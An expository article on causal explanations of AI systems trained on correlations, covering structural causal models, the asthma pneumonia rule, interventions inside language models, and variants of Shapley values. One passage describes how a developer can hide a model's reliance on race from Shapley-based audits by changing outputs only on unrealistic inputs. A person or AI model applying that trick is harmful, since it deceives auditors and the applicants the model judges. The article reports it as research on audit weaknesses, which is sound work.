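# Causal Models as Explanations of AI Systems Trained on Correlations

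## Causal models, correlational training and the two things an explanation can be about

A causal explanation of an AI system identifies what makes the system produce one output rather than another. It can be a graph with arrows, a set of equations, or a plain sentence such as "the bank's program would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned more". Researchers build such explanations for medical risk scores, game-playing agents and large language models. Most of these systems are correlational learners, meaning that they learned by fitting predictions to recorded data, and nothing in that process required them to learn what causes what. Causal statements about a correlational learner are easy to misread because the same sentence can be about the model or about the part of the world that its training data describe.

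### Structural causal models and interventions

Researchers usually write causal claims down as a structural causal model, a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to develop. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as having four parts: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; variables V, which the model accounts for; a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its direct causes; and a probability distribution over U. Once the values of U are set, the functions determine the values of V. The model can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

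The medical example has three variables in V, each either 0 or 1. Z records whether a patient has high blood pressure, X whether the patient takes a certain drug, and Y whether the patient survives. A background variable represents natural resistance to the disease, which a quarter of the population has. Among resistant patients, 95% have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Doctors prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, so 90% of patients with high blood pressure take it, compared with 10% of other patients. All resistant patients survive if they take the drug, and 70% survive if they don't. The drug kills all other patients, 30% of whom would survive without it.

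An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves all the other functions alone, which in the graph means deleting the arrows that point into X. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is then the survival rate among patients who happen to take the drug, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the survival rate if a health official makes everybody take it. The two come out very differently:

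| | Drug (X = 1) | No drug (X = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Survival among patients observed with this value of X | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Survival if everyone receives this value of X | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Share of resistant patients among those observed | 0.74 | 0.05 |

The last row explains the other two. Learning that a patient took the drug is good news because it is evidence that the patient is resistant. Forcing the drug on everyone makes nobody more resistant, so only the resistant quarter survives. Resistance is a confounder, a common cause of taking the drug (through blood pressure) and of surviving. Someone who knew the graph could still get the right answer from the observed records by comparing treated with untreated patients at each level of blood pressure, then averaging over the whole population. The records alone don't show that this is the right calculation.

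Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns how one observation changes our expectation of another. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note from UCLA, gives the example that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns the results of acting, such as doubling a price. Counterfactual questions are about how a past case would have turned out under different conditions, such as whether a headache would have passed without the aspirin. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as typically looking forward and counterfactual ones as looking back. In the drug example, one can ask how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. The answer is about 2%, but no experiment could measure it, because nobody can rerun those patients' illness. A fully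 specified structural causal model answers questions at all three levels, but Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher level.

### What prediction error rewards

Training by prediction error uses observed pairs of inputs x and outcomes y to find a function f that makes the average error over those pairs small, for instance the mean of (y − f(x))². If f gives the answer c for some input x, the expected squared error is the variance of Y among cases with that input, plus (c − E[Y | X = x])². The choice of c does not affect the variance, so the best answer is the conditional mean E[Y | X = x], which for a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0 equals P(Y = 1 | X = x). Language models minimise a logarithmic error when they learn to predict the next word, and the optimum is again the conditional distribution in the data. Even perfect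 training therefore yields a quantity of the first level.

The drug example shows how strongly training favors correlations over causal effects. A predictor whose only input is X achieves its lowest mean squared error, 0.21, by outputting 0.74 for patients on the drug and 0.32 for the others. Outputting the interventional probabilities, 0.25 and 0.40, would raise the error to 0.28, so training would penalize the causally correct answers.

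The prediction error is the same whether the input causes the outcome, the outcome causes the input, or a confounder produces both. The correlation only has to hold in the training and test data. For example, toothpaste sales can predict floss sales even if giving toothpaste away would not increase floss sales. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes standard machine learning models as generally able to handle only observational questions. Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised learning at the level of association and reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives the results of its actions, at the level of intervention.

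### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of a predictor gaining from such a correlation, which comes from a large medical project of the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One of the methods tested, a program that learned readable rules, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked well. Neural networks were the most accurate models tested, but the researchers decided against using them on patients. They reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely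 had too, and nobody could check what else the networks had picked up.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 features for each, and a death rate of about 11%. They fitted a model of the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where g converts a probability into log odds, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a correction for a pair of features. Because the terms simply add up, a reader can plot each one and see how much it contributes. The model was slightly more accurate than the less readable methods that they tried alongside it, and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk.

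"Asthma lowers the score" is a true claim about the model, which anyone can check by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record and running the model again. "Asthma protects patients with pneumonia" is a claim about the world, and it is false because, without hospital care, asthmatics run a much higher risk than other patients. The two claims are independent. In the repair that Caruana and colleagues propose, a doctor can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it by hand so that asthma raises the score. This makes the first claim false but doesn't change how asthma affects patients.

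The world-level claim is false as a prediction of what would happen if asthmatics' care changed. Buijsman (2023), in *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning*, describes the level of medical care as a confounder that biases the estimate. Strictly, care lies on the causal path from asthma to survival rather than being a common cause of both, since asthma prompts intensive care and intensive care prevents death. A hospital that kept its admission policy would therefore continue to have fewer deaths among asthmatics. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, grants that asthmatics do have less risk, but only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. The project needed to know what would happen if a hospital sent such a patient home. That is a question about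 an intervention on care, and the model's asthma term has the wrong sign for answering it. In the slides of a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the same model a good one for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

The gap between what is certain about the model and what is known about patients is wider for other terms. The model treats a respiration rate of 0 as low risk because the records use 0 for a rate that nobody measured. The curve for age jumps at 67, which might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, or a correlation with something unmeasured. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the score, and Caruana and colleagues suspect, but have not established, that early and aggressive care is again the reason. They write that their models "accurately explain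 the predictions they make" but are based on correlation. Adding or removing features and retraining would change the remaining curves, so even claims about the model hold only for that trained model, not for the method that produced it.

### A trained network as a causal system

Model-level claims can be checked by inspecting an additive model directly. This isn't possible with a neural network, but the network is still a system of causes and effects in which one can look for them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model with 7 billion parameters as a causal model. The input text corresponds to the background variables. The activations (the numbers that each layer computes) and the final output are the variables in V, and the layers' operations are the functions. The network's computation graph, which shows which numbers feed into which, is therefore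 also its causal graph.

McGrath and colleagues gave the model prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They intervened by replacing the output of one attention layer, a component that moves information between words, with the output the same layer had produced on a different prompt. Then they let the rest of the computation run and measured how far the score of the model's preferred next word fell. It often fell less than the layer's own contribution would suggest. After they replaced the output of attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss, which could not have been predicted from a list of what each layer contributes in normal running.

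Such experiments are far easier on networks than on patients. The researcher knows every function exactly, can read every variable at once and can repeat the run as often as necessary. The researcher can also answer counterfactual questions by running the same input through the same network with a single number changed. But as McGrath and colleagues point out, the complete causal model has an enormous number of parameters, and apart from the inputs and outputs they have no obvious meaning. The full model is causally accurate but explains very little to a human reader, so much research looks for a smaller causal model that is a causal abstraction of it.

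A network can be a causal system without containing a causal model of anything. McGrath and colleagues state explicitly that they are not claiming that networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason causally. Buijsman makes a related point about methods that extract a small structural causal model from a trained network. The extracted model may capture the network's internal dependencies accurately and still be false of the world. Such a method would return the asthma rule if applied to a pneumonia predictor. It would return equations that violate the conservation of energy if applied to a climate predictor whose outputs violate it.

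Buijsman's more basic objection is to the word "causal". A machine learning model is software, which philosophers usually class as an abstract object. Its output depends on its input, since a different input would have given a different output, but strictly speaking the input does not cause the output. He exempts a particular implementation running on a physical machine, and he accepts that the dependence has the right structure for causal inference techniques.

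Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) are not responding to him, but their paper *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* provides a basis for a reply. They hold that any precise claim that a physical object carries out a computation has to start from a mathematical description of that object, in the form of a causal model. A structural causal model of pneumonia is also an abstract object, and doctors use it to make causal claims about patients. Likewise, when a researcher reports that overwriting layer 18 changed the answer, the computation graph describes a running machine. Somebody wrote different numbers into its memory, and it produced different text. The objection therefore applies to causal claims about a function considered apart from any machine, but not to the experiments that provide evidence for causal explanations of networks.

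### Faithfulness and what an explanation has to get right

If a causal explanation is a claim about the model, it can sound sensible and still be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. The asthma term is a faithful explanation that doctors find implausible, and its implausibility exposed the danger. Explanations are likely to be plausible but unfaithful when developers train a second program on explanations written by people and use it to justify the first program's outputs. The second program's explanations will sound right, but nothing makes them match what the first program computed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation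 that the judge takes for the model's real grounds. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would trust the model at the right moments and do better at their task, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human opinions of an explanation's quality out of tests of faithfulness. People who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model. They also recommend asking how far an explanation can be relied on for a given model,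 task or range of inputs, rather than judging it simply faithful or unfaithful, because every explanation simplifies and so will go wrong on some inputs.

They find no standard definition of a model's "reasoning process", which a faithful explanation is supposed to reflect. The philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation offers a way to define it. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) applies this account to prediction programs. On Woodward's account, to explain something is to say what would have been different under an intervention. X helps to explain Y if, in suitable background conditions, some intervention on X changes the distribution of Y. This accounts for an asymmetry that correlations lack. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse, even though either can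 be calculated from the other. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow by sloping the ground would not change the pole's height.

On this reading, an explanation of a trained model is faithful if it correctly predicts what the model would output under interventions on the model. Whether an explanation is faithful therefore depends on which interventions are considered. For example, suppose one program adds three numbers a, b and c by computing a + b and then adding c, while another computes b + c and then adds a. The two programs agree on every input, but overwriting the intermediate sum with 0 makes the first return c and the second return a. A description of the first program's steps is thus right about both programs when only their inputs are changed, but wrong about the second when its intermediate sum is changed.

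## Intervening on a model's input features

Changing a program's inputs requires only the ability to run it, while overwriting an intermediate sum requires access to its internals. Many methods for explaining single predictions change only the inputs. They run the model on altered inputs and give each input feature a score for its share in the output. The most popular scores are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, a method and software package that made Shapley values practical for complex models.

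### Dividing a prediction among the features

Take a model f with n input features and a case x, for which it outputs f(x). The average output over all cases is E[f(X)], and Shapley values split the difference f(x) − E[f(X)] among the features. Imagine learning the values of the features one at a time. At each stage we know some set S of them, and v(S) is the output we would expect from that knowledge. Each newly learned feature gets credit for the change in v. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value φᵢ of feature i is its average credit over all n! orders:

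φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The credits add up to f(x) − E[f(X)]. A feature that never changes v gets zero, and two features that always change v by the same amount get equal credit. Shapley's formula is the only one that has these properties and also satisfies a linearity condition.

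These guarantees are about v, but a trained model doesn't come with a v. The model needs a value for every feature, so somebody has to decide what to substitute for the features left out. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe this as often the most consequential modelling choice in the calculation.

A model with two features is enough to show why. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the model doesn't use x₂. In the data, both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. We want to explain the output when x₁ = x₂ = 1. That output is 1 and the average output is 0, so there is a credit of 1 to divide between the features. The value of v is 0 when we know neither feature, 1 when we know only x₁, and 1 when we know both. Only the fourth value, v({2}), is disputed. It is the expected output when we know only that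 x₂ = 1.

The observational version averages the output over the cases in the data that have x₂ = 1, or in general, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Because of the correlation, x₁ averages 0.8 in those cases, so v({2}) = 0.8. Feature x₂ then adds 0.8 if we learn it first and nothing if we learn it second, while x₁ adds 1 or 0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ a Shapley value of 0.6 and x₂ a value of 0.4, so x₂ gets two fifths of the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

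The interventional version holds x₂ at 1 and draws x₁ from all the cases in the data, whatever their value of x₂. In symbols, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where the remaining features keep their usual joint distribution. This gives v({2}) = 0 and Shapley values of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions of v agree only if the features are independent, which real features rarely are.

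### Real-world features and the numbers fed to the model

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the interventional version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a real-world feature, such as a patient's blood pressure, from the number entered into the model. The two normally match, but we can enter a different number. Changing the input x₂ doesn't change the input x₁, even if the two quantities are closely linked in the patient's body. The other inputs therefore keep their usual distribution, and the expected output under do(X_S = x_S) is exactly the independent average. The only causal knowledge this calculation needs is that the inputs cause the output, so it doesn't require a graph of how the features affect one another in the world.

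This makes the interventional version a model-level claim in the strict sense. It also reverses the usual account of SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined v with the observational average and used the independent average as an approximation that was easier to compute. In the view of Janzing and colleagues, the independent average was the right quantity, and researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional distribution more accurately were making it worse. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) still presents the older account. It introduces independent averaging as a simplified form of the observational values and adds that practitioners have widely adopted it.

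Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests on linear models, where they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. The interventional values came closer to this target than the observational ones. But in a linear model the exact interventional value is that same product, so anyone who prefers observational values would reject the target along with the result. The case for interventional values therefore has to depend on the argument about what we intervene on.

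Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, accept that argument when the goal is to explain the algorithm alone, but they intervene on the real-world features. Setting a feature then also changes whatever it causes, and those changes reach the model through its other inputs. In the two-feature example, v({2}) becomes the expected value of x₁ after somebody sets x₂ to 1 in the world, which depends on why the two features are correlated.

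| Version | v({2}) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, if a third variable causes both | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the case in which x₂ causes x₁ with bicycle rentals. Suppose a model predicts rentals from temperature (x₁) and doesn't use the season (x₂). The interventional values are identical for an autumn day and a winter day that both reach 13 degrees. Yet 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter, and psychological research suggests that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. The causal values attribute part of the prediction to season because season affects temperature. The method can also split each value into a direct and an indirect effect, and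 the 0.4 for x₂ in the table is entirely indirect. If we count only the order in which the cause comes before its effect, the values become 0.2 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂. Heskes and colleagues think that whether it is better to use all orders or only this one may depend on the context.

The last three rows of the table describe the same model and data, and differ only in what they assume about the world. A causal Shapley value is therefore a claim about both the model and the world. It describes how the output would respond if somebody changed the feature itself and that change affected the other features. If the assumed causal graph is wrong, the claim is false, however well we know the model. The observational values stay at 0.6 and 0.4 under every graph. They match the causal values in one row, but we can't determine from their calculation whether that row's graph is the correct one.

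### Loan applicants and leukaemia genes

Lundberg and Lee, writing with Chen and Janizek, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the purpose. They first reproduced the puzzle on health survey data from 25,535 people, using a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so the interventional values gave it no credit. The observational values gave it a noticeable share because it correlates with the inputs. That share misdescribes the model's arithmetic, but Chen and colleagues think observational values can be useful when a developer leaves out a sensitive feature, because they can reveal that the model relies on stand-ins for it.

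In their first application, Chen and colleagues consider applicants who are refused a bank loan and want to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict default, then reset each applicant's features to the average one after another, starting with those that had the largest Shapley values. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they ordered the features by interventional values, which is why they call these values "true to the model". This result was nearly guaranteed, because in this kind of model a feature's interventional value measures how much resetting it to its mean changes the log odds. The experiment also changes only the entries on an application, whereas a real applicant has to change their circumstances. Moving to a better-paid job may alter several entries at once, and predicting the bank's response to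 that requires a causal graph of the kind Heskes and colleagues assume.

The second application is a search for genes that determine the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took real gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by observational values recovered more of the 40 at each position in the list than ranking them by interventional values, because observational values can give credit to a dropped gene that is correlated with one the lasso kept. An elastic net, which divides its weight among correlated genes, can also spread the credit while keeping the interventional values.

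They call the observational values here "true to the data." These values give credit to any gene that correlates with a relevant one, including genes that do nothing. That helps when a laboratory is going to test the shortlist by experiment, but the ranking doesn't establish a cause. Researchers still frame the dispute in these terms. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for users who have a dataset and a model's predictions but can't run the model, and notes that explanations true to the data are then the only kind available.

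### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to independent averaging is that it runs the model on combinations of features that no real case has. In the two-feature example, it pairs x₂ = 1 with values such as x₁ = −2, which is more than four standard deviations below the usual value of x₁ when x₂ = 1. This does no harm when f is x₁, but a flexible model's output may be arbitrary for such combinations because it had no training examples of them.

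*On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) shows how much a model's outputs on impossible inputs can affect its interventional Shapley values. In one example, x₂ is 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, so x₁ = −1 with x₂ = 1 is impossible. One model is the formula x₁ + x₁x₂. The other is a decision tree that splits on x₂ first and gives the same outputs within the range of its training data. On impossible inputs, the formula extrapolates linearly, while the tree's output stays constant. Both models output −1 when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0, but Rozenfeld's expressions give interventional values of −1.45 for x₁ and 0.05 for x₂ with the formula, and −0.75 and −0.65 with the tree.

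Each pair of numbers is correct for its own model, because the two models are different functions. But a user who only cares how a model treats real cases gets an answer that depends on behaviour that training never constrained. A dishonest developer can exploit this. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes a demonstration in which Slack and colleagues took models that judged every realistic case by a sensitive feature, such as race, and changed their behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. The sensitive feature's Shapley value disappeared, so an auditor who trusted the scores would have approved a model that discriminated against real applicants.

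The observational version avoids impossible inputs, but it gives credit to unused features. It also requires an estimate of how each group of features depends on the others, and any error in that estimate passes into the explanation, as *ExplainerPFN* points out. Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It intervenes on the inputs as Janzing and colleagues do, then discards the results that fall outside a region Z where real data lie:

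v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

Changing the model outside Z can no longer change the explanation, but a feature the model doesn't use can again receive credit. In the two-feature example, if Z is the ellipse that holds the most typical 95% of cases, then fixing x₂ at 1 rules out low values of x₁. As a result, v({2}) is about 0.44, and the credits are 0.78 for x₁ and 0.22 for the unused x₂, which is a smaller share than x₂ had before.

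Rozenfeld's own remedy is to sort the cases into groups within which impossible combinations don't arise, and to average independently inside each group. The groups have different baselines, so somebody has to decide which feature gets credit for the difference. In the example above, x₂ gets none of the credit if x₁ determines x₂, and all of it if x₂ determines the sign of x₁. Rozenfeld applied the method to about 680,000 French motor insurance records, in which very young drivers seldom have the best no-claims rating. With ordinary interventional values, being aged 30 to 40 appeared to lower a driver's predicted claims. This effect was no longer evident with separate age groups and the assumption that age affects the rating. Here too, avoiding unrealistic inputs required a causal assumption about the world.

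If a claim is only about the model, one can accept the strange inputs, since the model still returns an output for them. Users may even prefer the resulting explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared several versions of Shapley values, including one that draws every missing feature separately, which breaks even more of the dependence in the data. Analysts rated that version the clearest. However, their rating concerns the plausibility of the explanations and is little evidence of whether the scores describe how the model treats realistic cases.

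### Importance scores as evidence about the world

Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions about the process that generated the data, and that studies rarely state these assumptions. Janzing and colleagues' argument does not need them for the numbers fed to a program. The warning is right about the things those numbers describe, and simulations show several ways that causal claims about them can be wrong.

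SHAP's documentation includes an example in an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. They simulated 10,000 subscribers to a product and trained a model to predict from eight features who would renew. Customers who reported more bugs got higher scores for renewal, and customers with larger discounts got lower ones. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and discounts help slightly. The model had no access to the confounder, which is how much a customer needs the product. People who need it report more bugs, and the sales staff offer discounts to those who don't. Advertising also got a positive score despite having no effect, because it carried information about two measured features that do affect renewal. The scores did match the true effect for the state of the economy, which was independent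 of everything else. Dillon and colleagues conclude that a predictive model needs this sort of independence to yield causal effects, and that it is uncommon outside experiments.

Importance scores can also miss a variable that matters, as *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) demonstrates. Vowels simulated 10,000 cases with eight predictors and an outcome, Y. The variable of interest, X, affects Y only through another predictor, D. Raising X by one unit raises Y by two, and the correlation between X and Y is 0.92. Vowels then trained a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network, and computed importance scores for each model.

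With all eight predictors included, X was not important by any of the scores. The regression and the network relied on D, on another cause, K, and on H, which is an effect of Y. The random forest relied almost entirely on H. When Vowels removed H, the regression and the network still relied on D and K rather than X, while the forest switched to D and a distant cause, C. X became important for the regression and the network only after Vowels also removed D, and even then the forest relied more on G, an effect of D. In a control dataset with eight independent causes of equal strength, every method gave them equal importance.

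This happens because a variable improves prediction only by what it adds to the others. Once a model has D and K, X carries no further information about Y, even though changing X would change Y more than changing D by the same amount. An epidemiologist looking for risk factors could discard a real one this way. The simulation uses a single graph with linear effects, so it proves that the failure can happen but not how often it does. The scores for the regression and the network were accurate about those models, which made little use of X. Vowels therefore recommends keeping such scores for questions about the model. To explore the data, Vowels suggests measuring how much information each variable on its own shares with the outcome, or running algorithms that infer a graph from patterns of independence. The algorithm Vowels tried recovered most of the connections but misplaced one and left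 the direction of several undetermined.

Even the sign of a score can mislead. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Both the carbohydrates and the disease raise the reading. Under their equations, a reading of 130 after a carbohydrate intake of 60 implies a 21% probability of diabetes, while the same reading after an intake of 85 implies only 0.5%, because the larger breakfast accounts for the reading. Carbohydrates therefore get a negative Shapley value, as though a large breakfast protected against diabetes. Martin and Haufe change the formula to treat the feature of interest as observed and the other features as set by intervention in the world. Carbohydrates then get a score of zero. The change requires a causal graph, and they argue that no method using only the data and the model could remove the problem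 in general.

A score of zero for breakfast size would be right about diabetes but would poorly describe an accurate diabetes predictor, which has to lower its output when the same reading follows a bigger breakfast. The negative score is therefore correct for checking models, although Martin and Haufe consider it a hazard there as well as in science. The danger is reading it as a statement about patients.

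### What readers take from an explanation

Many explanations for lay users are counterfactual sentences about a single input. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, tested whether such sentences change what people believe about the world. They asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. The 30 people in the control group heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system had used nine factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also read, for each factor, that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if the factor had applied to Tom. Some factors, like an advanced degree, plausibly raise salaries. Others are more likely to result from a high salary, like a penthouse flat, or have nothing to do with salary, like an office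 plant.

For every factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they expected people with it to earn more and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary. Tešić and Hahn used the recommendation as their measure of causal belief. Recommendations were stronger in the group that received explanations than in either other group (p < 0.001 for both comparisons), while the prediction alone made no detectable difference (p = 0.74). Hearing the AI's prediction did raise expectations of higher earnings, but adding explanations did not raise them significantly further (p = 0.36). So the explanations seem to have affected beliefs about what causes a high salary without much affecting beliefs about what is associated with one. Tešić and Hahn found no significant change for degrees and employment sector, which people already thought worth recommending.

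The effect was small (η² = 0.03, roughly 3% of the variation), and Tešić and Hahn considered the first experiment too small to detect it reliably. They repeated the experiment with 271 people in six groups, half of which also read a note that AI systems learn correlations and that a correlated factor need not cause a higher salary. Without the note, explanations again raised the recommendations. With the note, recommendations in the explanation group were lower (p = 0.01) and did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction. The explanations were invented for the study, and in all of them the factor raised the predicted salary. A recommendation may also partly reflect deference to the system. Still, a reader who advises Tom to buy an office plant has treated an explanation of the program's prediction as evidence of what raises salaries.

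Shapley values can interfere with professional judgement too. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at six job centres in an EU country, where counsellors judged each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. At three centres, 77 counsellors saw a model's risk score. At the other three, 79 counsellors also saw the six features with the largest SHAP values. Their decisions were worse when the display included a feature whose apparent effect contradicted what they already believed. Wan and colleagues attribute this to "causal overattribution", in which the conflict draws attention to one feature and away from the rest. The experiment measured decisions, not causal beliefs, so this mechanism is an interpretation. It also randomised only six centres, so differences between them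 could account for part of the result.

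## Causal graphs over concepts that people recognise

A loan model receives incomes and debts, which an applicant can discuss, but an image classifier receives pixels. Sani and colleagues ran SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, on a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Both methods highlighted large areas of lung. A radiologist would want to know whether the network responded to fluid or to trapped air, but can't tell from a highlighted area because both can occur in the same part of the chest. Single pixels also have little effect. Changing one background pixel in a photograph doesn't change the predicted label, but replacing the whole background may. People therefore ask for explanations in terms of concepts such as fluid in the lung or a curved beak.

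### A common cause that nobody labelled

Janzing and colleagues did not need a causal graph of the world because the analyst has all of a model's inputs. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) estimates the effects of inputs from recorded inputs and outputs, assuming that there are no unobserved confounders. This assumption is reasonable for a complete list of inputs but much less reasonable for a list of concepts, because someone chose the concepts and may have left out one that the model relies on, such as the lighting.

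Sani and colleagues assume that a disease Y causes the findings Z, the findings determine the pixels X, and the network computes its output Ŷ from the pixels. Suppose a disease causes two findings and the network reacts only to the pixels that show the first. The second finding will still correlate with the output, because the disease causes both findings. The disease is not on the list of findings, so it is a hidden confounder.

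A hidden confounder can also make a relevant concept look irrelevant. In one of their examples, the output depends on three concepts:

Ŷ = μ₀Z₁Z₃ + μ₁Z₁ + μ₂Z₂.

When Z₁ has exactly its average value and all three concepts are on the list, the interventional Shapley value of Z₁ is ½μ₀(E[Z₁]E[Z₃] − E[Z₁Z₃]), or minus half of μ₀ times the covariance of Z₁ and Z₃. If μ₀ is 1 and the covariance is 0.8, the value is −0.4. An analyst who has left out Z₃ can adjust only for Z₂ and gets (z₁ − E[Z₁])(μ₀z₃ + μ₁), which is zero here even though changing Z₁ would generally change the output. The exact zero depends on Z₁ having its average value, so the example shows that the error is possible but not that it is common.

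### Learning a graph from labels and predictions

The method that Sani and colleagues first posted in 2020 and published in 2025 allows for such hidden causes. The analyst takes images that people have labelled with concepts and records the model's prediction for each. The analyst then gives only the labels and predictions, without the pixels or the model's internals, to FCI (Fast Causal Inference), an algorithm for finding causal graphs in data that may have unmeasured common causes.

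FCI starts with a graph that connects every pair of variables. For each pair, it tests whether the two are independent, either outright or among cases that agree on some set of other variables, and it deletes the connection if it finds such a set. A series of rules then works out from the pattern of independences which way the remaining connections can point. The analyst supplies one fact in advance, that a prediction cannot cause what is in the image. Three kinds of edge can then link a concept to the prediction:

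| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | The concept is a cause of the prediction |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | The concept is not a cause, and a hidden common cause links it to the prediction |
| Z ∘→ Ŷ | The concept may be a cause, but the data don't rule out a hidden common cause |

A simulation by Sani and colleagues shows how correlations can reveal a variable that nobody measured. They generated black-and-white images of circles, triangles, and horizontal and vertical bars. Circles appeared at random in a quarter of the images. Triangles appeared in 12% of images with neither a circle nor a horizontal bar, in 33% of those with only a circle, and in 55% of those with only a horizontal bar. The classifier consisted of a network that recognised the shapes and a logistic regression on that network's outputs. It was right for 78% of images, and the regression's coefficients confirmed that only the two kinds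 of bar affected its predictions.

They then left horizontal bars off the list of concepts, as an expert might do by mistake. Triangles correlate with the prediction because horizontal bars affect both, so an ordinary importance score would have counted triangles as important. FCI instead connected triangles to the prediction with a double-headed arrow, and it marked vertical bars as a possible cause. It could rule out an effect of triangles on the prediction because circles make triangles more common but don't correlate with the prediction, as they would if triangles affected it. The prediction can't affect the image either, so a concept missing from the list must connect triangles with the prediction, though the analyst doesn't learn which one.

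This inference assumes what statisticians call faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection rather than two effects that happen to cancel out. This sense of the word is unrelated to faithful explanations. The method also assumes that the true label causes the concepts, not the reverse, and that no concept fully determines another. Even if these assumptions hold, the data may not rule out confounding anywhere in the graph, in which case the analyst can identify little more than "possible" causes.

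### Birds and chest X-rays

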